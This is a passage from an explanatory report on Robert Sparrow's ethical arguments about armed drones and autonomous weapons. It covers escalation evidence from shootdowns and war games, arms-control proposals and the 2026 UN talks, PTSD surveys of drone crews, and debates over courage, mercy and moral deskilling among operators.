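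But the United States had been using armed Predators since 2001, and the number of strikes rose sharply only when the rules changed. Until 2008, the targets in Pakistan were named leaders of militant groups. From then on, operators could also attack groups of armed men who merely behaved like militants. Strikes fell to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, as officials put more weight on avoiding civilian deaths. Drones made the campaign possible, but its size depended on what officials allowed. The figures also can't show what the United States would have done without drones, which might have been nothing, a few commando raids or something much bloodier.

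Pakistan's behaviour supports Di Nucci's argument. Its government authorised the first strike after its own ground forces failed to take the area, and at first claimed to have carried out the attack itself. It also publicly criticised the Americans. A government can keep up this pretence much more easily with a drone than with a battalion of foreign soldiers.

Libya is better evidence for Sparrow's own explanation. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it could continue the air campaign there without a vote, partly because there were no American troops on the ground and little risk of American casualties. The United States carried out 145 drone strikes in Libya between April and October that year, but piloted aircraft also took part, so robots can't have been the whole reason the risk was low.

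### When someone shoots down a drone

Sparrow expected encounters between robots to lead to accidental wars. Evidence from shootdowns suggests that losing a robot may be less likely to cause escalation than losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia ignored the loss in public. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American Global Hawk worth $130 million in 2019, President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike.

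Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, calls this pattern "remote-controlled restraint" and tested it in seven war games with 28 players, most of them military personnel. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four of the seven teams learned that they had lost a Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a piloted aircraft and its crew of four. Each team had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander.

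All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the others did. The teams that had lost a Predator preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. One player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Seven games is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three teams had been more aggressive than the rest to begin with, random assignment would have given all three the crewed aircraft only one time in 35.

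The games can't separate the loss of a crewed aircraft from the death of its crew, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. The pilot was killed in some versions of the survey and captured or rescued in others. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from doing nothing to an air strike on the missile site. On average they wanted a harsher response to the loss of a piloted aircraft than of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

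This is the best experimental evidence on escalation, and it counts against Sparrow's fear. But all the players were planning for an American commander, who doesn't have to worry about voters as a president does, and no opposing team could retaliate. More importantly, the drone was unarmed and the shooting was already over. Sparrow worried about armed robots near a border and a government with minutes to decide whether they were attacking. Such a country would have much more at stake than the price of a lost aircraft.

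Restraint may also encourage more incidents. Lin-Greenberg found in another war game that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he adds that governments are also more willing to send drones into a dispute. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if there were three times as many clashes and each was half as likely to escalate, the total risk would still go up by half.

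Recent clashes between states don't settle whether drones make war more likely. When India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, both sent large numbers of drones across the border. The fighting had begun with Indian missile and air strikes, and it is unclear whether the drones made it worse or gave both sides a less drastic option. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of them down and Poland asked its allies for formal consultations, but neither Poland nor its allies attacked Russia in return. This fits Lin-Greenberg's theory, and it also suggests that a state may risk sending drones where it would hesitate to send bombers.

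There is hardly any evidence on the last part of Sparrow's argument, that a machine could start a war by its own decision. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) recommended more war games on the subject and a closer look at cases in which autonomous systems had attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake. Roughly this kind of mistake happened in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet. The attacks killed friendly aircrew, but a similar mistake on a tense border would kill people whose government was already expecting an attack.

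### Arms control and the UN talks

Sparrow's proposals in *Predators or Plowshares?* deal mainly with surprise attack. He would start by limiting the range of armed robots and the length of their missions, so that they could not loiter near other countries. If states refused because they want robots for their range and endurance, they should at least keep armed robots a certain distance from each other's territory in peacetime. Failing that, they should limit the destructive power of the weapons that long-range robots carry. He also wanted states to find a way to resist the drive towards autonomous weapons, though he knew this proposal would be more controversial.

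The physicists Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud had already proposed a ban on autonomous "killer robots" in 2002, according to E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*. In September 2009 Sparrow, Altmann, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Its original aims were close to Sparrow's proposals and included a ban on armed autonomous systems and limits on the range, weapons and threatening deployment of armed systems under human control.

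Sparrow acknowledged that any of this would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can measure an aircraft's fuel tanks and count its missiles, but two robots with the same engines, sensors and weapons may have very different abilities because they run different software. Engineers can develop that software in a simulator, without observable test flights, and install it as an update, so a remote-controlled drone could become autonomous overnight and look exactly the same. Controlling the research is no easier, since work on robot football or search and rescue can also improve weapons. Sparrow took these problems as a reason to start before the software existed. He noted that similar difficulties arise with treaties on chemical and biological weapons and are managed to some extent.

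Sparrow didn't expect the United States to be interested in binding rules while it was so far ahead, but he thought its lead might be challenged within two or three decades, because robots are easier than most weapons to build from commercial parts. The challenge came sooner than he expected, but the US government still opposes binding rules.

Governments have concentrated on autonomy, the hardest of Sparrow's limits to verify. They discuss it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states wanted a new law. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. An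 all-night session ended on the morning of 21 November without overcoming Russian objections.

The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028. Any party, including the states with the most to lose from an agreement, can still block one then.

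## Operators and military culture: studies of drone crews and arguments about courage

In the sentence that Pejcinovic quotes from the 2011 chapter, Sparrow also finds it hard not to think that geographical and emotional distance makes it more likely that "operators of Robotic Weapons will make the decision to kill too lightly". If he is right, drones will lead to needless deaths even in wars that governments were right to fight.

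### Distance and the decision to kill

Two years earlier, in *Predators or Plowshares?*, Sparrow had written that killing may be significantly easier for someone who has seen the target only as pixels on a screen. But he also compared drones with the weapons they would replace. The crew of a battleship shelling a coast from miles offshore, or of a B-52 bombing a whole area, has hardly any contact with the people it kills. Since people tolerate those methods, he concluded that remote killing does not by itself justify arms control. By the 2010 interview, he was calling the objection weak, partly because drone crews see their victims.

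These statements are mostly compatible if they make different comparisons. A Predator operator may be less reluctant to kill than an infantryman who has to face the enemy, but more reluctant than a gunner who never sees where the shell lands. The word "emotional" is harder to reconcile with the interview, because someone who watches his victims die is not obviously emotionally distant from them. Sparrow doesn't seem to have settled the matter. He called the evidence on operators' reluctance to kill ambiguous in *War without virtue?* (2013) and still thought it mixed in *Drones, courage, and military culture* (2015).

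As weapons gained range over the centuries, physical and psychological distance grew together. *The Distance Paradox*, a Royal Air Force article on crews of the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, describes how drones separate the two, because the crew is thousands of miles away but has an intimate view of the target. The Intercept (2021) reports an example from Wayne Phelps, who questioned drone crews for a book. An intelligence analyst had watched one man "being a normal dad" every day for six months, and found it emotionally hard when the time came to strike him. A sensor operator, who works the drone's camera, said his worst day was when he watched a son pick up the pieces of the father he had just killed.

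### Surveys of drone crews

Sparrow said in 2010 that several sources had told him rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among Predator operators were "extremely high". He gave the plausible explanation that the crews see the bloody results of their attacks but live at home in Nevada, without the informal ways of coping that soldiers develop together on deployment.

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, surveyed 1,084 US Air Force operators of Predators and Reapers, about half of those they invited. On an anonymous online checklist, the operators rated how much each of 17 symptoms, such as disturbing memories and trouble sleeping, had bothered them over the past month. Forty-seven operators, or 4.3 per cent, reported a pattern of symptoms that fits the psychiatric criteria for PTSD. Only 17, or 1.6 per cent, scored 50 or more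 out of 85, a common cut-off for high risk. In an earlier survey of 670 operators, 5 per cent had reached that score.

Chappelle and colleagues compare the 4.3 per cent rate among drone crews with rates of 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment, and with the 8.7 per cent of Americans who can expect to develop PTSD at some point in their lives. Because the 4.3 per cent counts symptoms over a single month, a better comparison is the 3.5 per cent of American adults who have PTSD in a given year. The drone crews' rate is only slightly higher than that.

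The survey may have missed some cases. An operator who fears for his career has a reason to play down his symptoms, and the checklist can't detect this. Half the crews also didn't answer. But for the overall rate to reach even 10 per cent, about 15.5 per cent of those who didn't answer would have to meet the criteria, more than three times the rate among those who answered.

Later surveys give somewhat higher figures. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), also by Chappelle and colleagues, covers 715 Air Force crew members who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened. Of these, 6.15 per cent met the criteria, an unsurprising rise given that the survey left out people who had seen nothing traumatic. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cite a large study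 of US Army drone operators that found a rate of 8.2 per cent within 24 months. In Israel, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, tested 41 operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. Their average depression and anxiety scores were well below the level for a diagnosis, though an average can hide a few people with severe symptoms.

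None of these rates is "extremely high", and by 2015 Sparrow had dropped the claim. He wrote that the published data put drone operators at about the same risk as pilots of crewed aircraft, and did not show that watching the target on video makes them especially vulnerable. But PTSD is only one kind of harm. According to *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, published by the American special operations association SOAA, the US defence act for fiscal 2026 orders a study that also covers depression, burnout and moral injury, which is distress at having done or witnessed something that violates one's moral beliefs.

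American figures are a poor guide to Ukraine, where many drone pilots work so close to the front that they are in almost constant danger. Xue and colleagues report that 21.5 per cent of Ukrainian personnel exposed to combat had complex PTSD, a form that also brings lasting problems with emotions, self-image and relationships. That figure covers combat troops in general, so it doesn't show whether flying drones is better or worse for soldiers' mental health than fighting in a trench.

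### Distress and restraint

In 2013 Sparrow treated reports of PTSD as a sign that killing by drone takes moral courage, but in 2015 he rejected that inference. Even a very high rate of PTSD would not show that operators are reluctant to kill, because people can suffer from the memory of something that didn't trouble them when they did it. He suspected that this is fairly common among soldiers, and that remembering how untroubled they were is part of what makes the memory traumatic.

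Some of the distress may have little to do with killing. In the 2014 survey, operators who worked more than 50 hours a week were more than twice as likely to meet the criteria for PTSD as those who worked less. Trouble sleeping was the most common complaint even among operators without PTSD, about a third of whom reported it. Many worked rotating shifts, which disturb sleep in any job. In the 2019 survey, crews who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders were more likely to have symptoms. An operator can be traumatised by watching a massacre he had no part in, while one who kills reluctantly but believes he was right may sleep well.

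Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, collected better evidence by asking drone pilots about their decisions to fire. C4ISRNET (2015) reports that he found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but held back because they thought the situation didn't call for a strike or that it would cause too much collateral damage. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 74 per cent of the pilots he interviewed reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, and the proportion was similar whatever their previous job or combat experience.

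The 22 refusals are evidence of restraint, but they would be stronger evidence if we also knew how many strikes the same pilots carried out and how many strikes pilots of crewed aircraft decline in similar circumstances. The 74 per cent is weaker evidence, because excitement is also an emotional reaction. Some of the operators Phelps questioned described a rush of adrenaline after a successful shot in support of troops on the ground. Sparrow also cites 2005 press reports that crews were eager to attack and that instructors had to remind trainees they were killing people and not just "shooting electrons".

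An operator's feelings are also only one influence on the decision to strike. Because a drone can watch a target for hours, commanders, lawyers and analysts can all take part, and Sparrow notes that militaries increasingly choose targets "by committee". This gives more people a chance to object, but it also means that a strike can be too hasty even if the person who fires is deeply reluctant. Surveys of crews would not reveal this.

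### The warrior virtues

In the 2010 interview Sparrow said that robotic weapons could "radically unsettle the self-image of soldiers". Someone who flies a drone from another continent doesn't need to be physically brave, fit or even able-bodied. Comradeship means less when members of the same unit fight from different places, and he doubted that anyone can really show mercy through a robot. He expected these changes eventually to cause problems for the internal culture of armed forces and for recruitment, though he acknowledged that only a minority of service members had ever needed to be brave or fit.

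In *War without virtue?*, Sparrow explained why an army should care about its soldiers' character. Rules need interpretation, and a soldier in battle often has no time to work through a complicated set of them. Armies therefore try to train good habits, or martial virtues. The US Marine Corps, for example, lists honour, courage and commitment. On this view, a courageous person tends to do the right thing, has the right motives, recognises courage and cowardice in others, and maintains the virtue by practising it among people who value it. An operator might act bravely now and then but not get enough practice to become brave.

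Sparrow's argument is simplest for physical courage, because nothing that happens to the drone can hurt its crew. His argument about loyalty also depends on risk. A B-52 crew may be out of reach of enemy fire, but its members' lives still depend on other people's work. Drone operators don't need their comrades' loyalty in this way, and they can do little to show loyalty in return beyond working long hours, as a civilian might.

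Sparrow accepted that operators may obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers on the ground, since they are less likely to act out of terror or rage. But he thought that people who face fewer temptations have less reason to develop a sense of honour. Soldiers also judge themselves partly by how they imagine their enemies and the local population see them, and a drone crew never meets either.

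Sparrow defines mercy as sparing someone out of compassion when killing or hurting them would be justified. An operator who carries out a committee's decision may have no chance to show mercy. Sparrow also suspected that no camera can convey enough of another person's reality to support genuine compassion, and he feared that crews would become callous over time. He admitted he had no room to defend the claim about cameras, which is the weakest part of his argument. The analyst who had watched a father for six months seems to have responded to him as a particular person, which Sparrow thought a screen might prevent.

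Sparrow himself raised the objection that a soldier may gladly give up the chance to be brave if it means keeping his legs, and that civilians may prefer a careful technician to a courageous warrior with a less accurate weapon. He replied that warrior codes have developed over many wars to restrain young men with terrible weapons, so armies should be very sure of whatever replaces those codes. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that drone crews behave worse. He also offered no evidence for his prediction about recruitment, such as a fall in applications from people who value courage.

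One episode suggests that military culture is more resilient than Sparrow feared. In 2013 the Pentagon announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal, open to drone operators, that would have ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. It cancelled the medal after an outcry. Sparrow opened his 2015 chapter with this controversy as a sign of ambivalence about drones. But the controversy also shows that, more than ten years after the first Predator strikes, many soldiers and members of the public still thought physical danger deserved a special honour.

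### Kirkpatrick's defence of drone operators

The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick argued that Sparrow and other critics define courage too narrowly. Operators know they risk psychological injury, so they need courage to come to work. They may also need moral courage, the willingness to do right despite the personal consequences. Kirkpatrick thought it could take moral courage to kill, and also to refuse an order to kill, since refusing can ruin a career.

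Sparrow accepted much of this, including that some operators kill reluctantly and need moral courage to do it. In his 2015 chapter and in a journal commentary, *Martial and Moral Courage in Teleoperated Warfare* (2015), he replied that most of the courage Kirkpatrick describes is not *martial* courage. Medics and chaplains also risk psychological harm, and people don't usually praise them as warriors for it. If an enemy bombed the drone base, the operators would need physical courage to report for duty, but so would the janitors. Refusing to kill may take the most courage of all, but conscientious objectors show the same kind of courage, and it would be odd to call it martial. Sparrow did allow, as an important exception, that an operator who kills in full awareness of what killing means may show a distinctively martial kind of moral courage.

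Kirkpatrick answered in *Reply to Sparrow* (2015). Rebera and Wood write in *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025) that he in effect insists that drone operators do engage in combat, so their courage is martial, and that the debate ends in deadlock. The disagreement is partly about whether the word "martial" applies. That matters for deciding who should get a combat medal, but much less for the people under the drone, because an operator who refuses an unlawful order protects them whether or not his courage is called martial.

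Others think the martial virtues should change with the work. Olsthoorn, in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, says that unmanned systems make physical courage largely obsolete, though the dominant view in the military is that they differ little from high-altitude bombing. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer, holds that a good warrior needs whatever qualities defending the community requires, according to a review of his book (NDU Press, 2023), so the martial virtues rightly differ from one kind of war to another. If so, drone operators may need patience and moral courage more than physical courage.

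### Losing the skill of moral judgement

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, extends the worry about practice to weapons that make decisions themselves. She calls the danger "moral deskilling", by analogy with machinists who lost their skills when factories automated their work. She argues that soldiers learn to use force well by repeatedly making decisions about it, getting feedback and copying people who are good at it, and that they would lose this practice if machines took over the decisions.

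This is a particular problem for the promise that a human will supervise autonomous weapons. Vallor imagines an officer who can veto a machine's attacks. To know when to overrule it, he needs experience of making such decisions, but the machine now makes them all. He may also be watching dozens of machines and have a fraction of a second to react. Vallor thinks the loss of moral skill would matter even if the machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. That is harder to accept, because acting on this view would put civilians at greater risk so that soldiers could keep their moral skills. Her point about supervision is stronger, because it gives even someone who cares only about saving lives a reason to keep soldiers in practice.

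Vallor doubted that simulators could supply the missing experience, because nothing serious is at stake in them. She preferred to limit automation to tasks that people do very badly, and to use artificial intelligence to show soldiers morally important features of the battlefield or give them feedback on their decisions. Her argument has less force against the Predator, because its crew has more time to think than an infantry squad and gets plenty of practice in deciding whether to fire, except when a committee has already made that decision.

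### Drone pilots in Ukraine

Rebera and Wood argue that drones disrupt the martial virtues far less than Sparrow supposed. They point out that soldiers often fear disgrace, or letting down their comrades, more than death, so training for courage has always been about more than physical danger. They don't think loyalty requires comrades to be close together, since armies already teach loyalty to a regiment or a state. They also don't think it is dishonourable to attack someone who can't shoot back, because soldiers are allowed to fire on a fleeing enemy who could regroup and fight again.

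Their main example of mercy is Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee whom Ukrainian drones hunted through his trenches in 2023. He came out, raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated, and after a brief discussion their officers ordered them to take him prisoner. A drone guided him to Ukrainian positions. The pilot who first made contact later said that he "still felt sorry for him", even though Anitin was an enemy.

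This is good evidence against Sparrow's suspicion that a camera cannot support compassion. It is less clearly mercy in his sense, which requires that killing Anitin would have been justified. If Anitin was genuinely surrendering, the laws of war already protected him, and the pilots were obliged to spare him. The officers also made the final decision, as Sparrow would have expected. One widely reported rescue doesn't show how often pilots ignore soldiers who try to surrender.

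Rebera and Wood acknowledge that many Ukrainian pilots are in grave danger. Such pilots need ordinary physical courage and depend on the soldiers around them, so their conduct can't show whether courage and loyalty survive among crews who are never at risk. Sparrow's argument about these virtues applies much more to a crew in Nevada than to a pilot in a dugout near the front.
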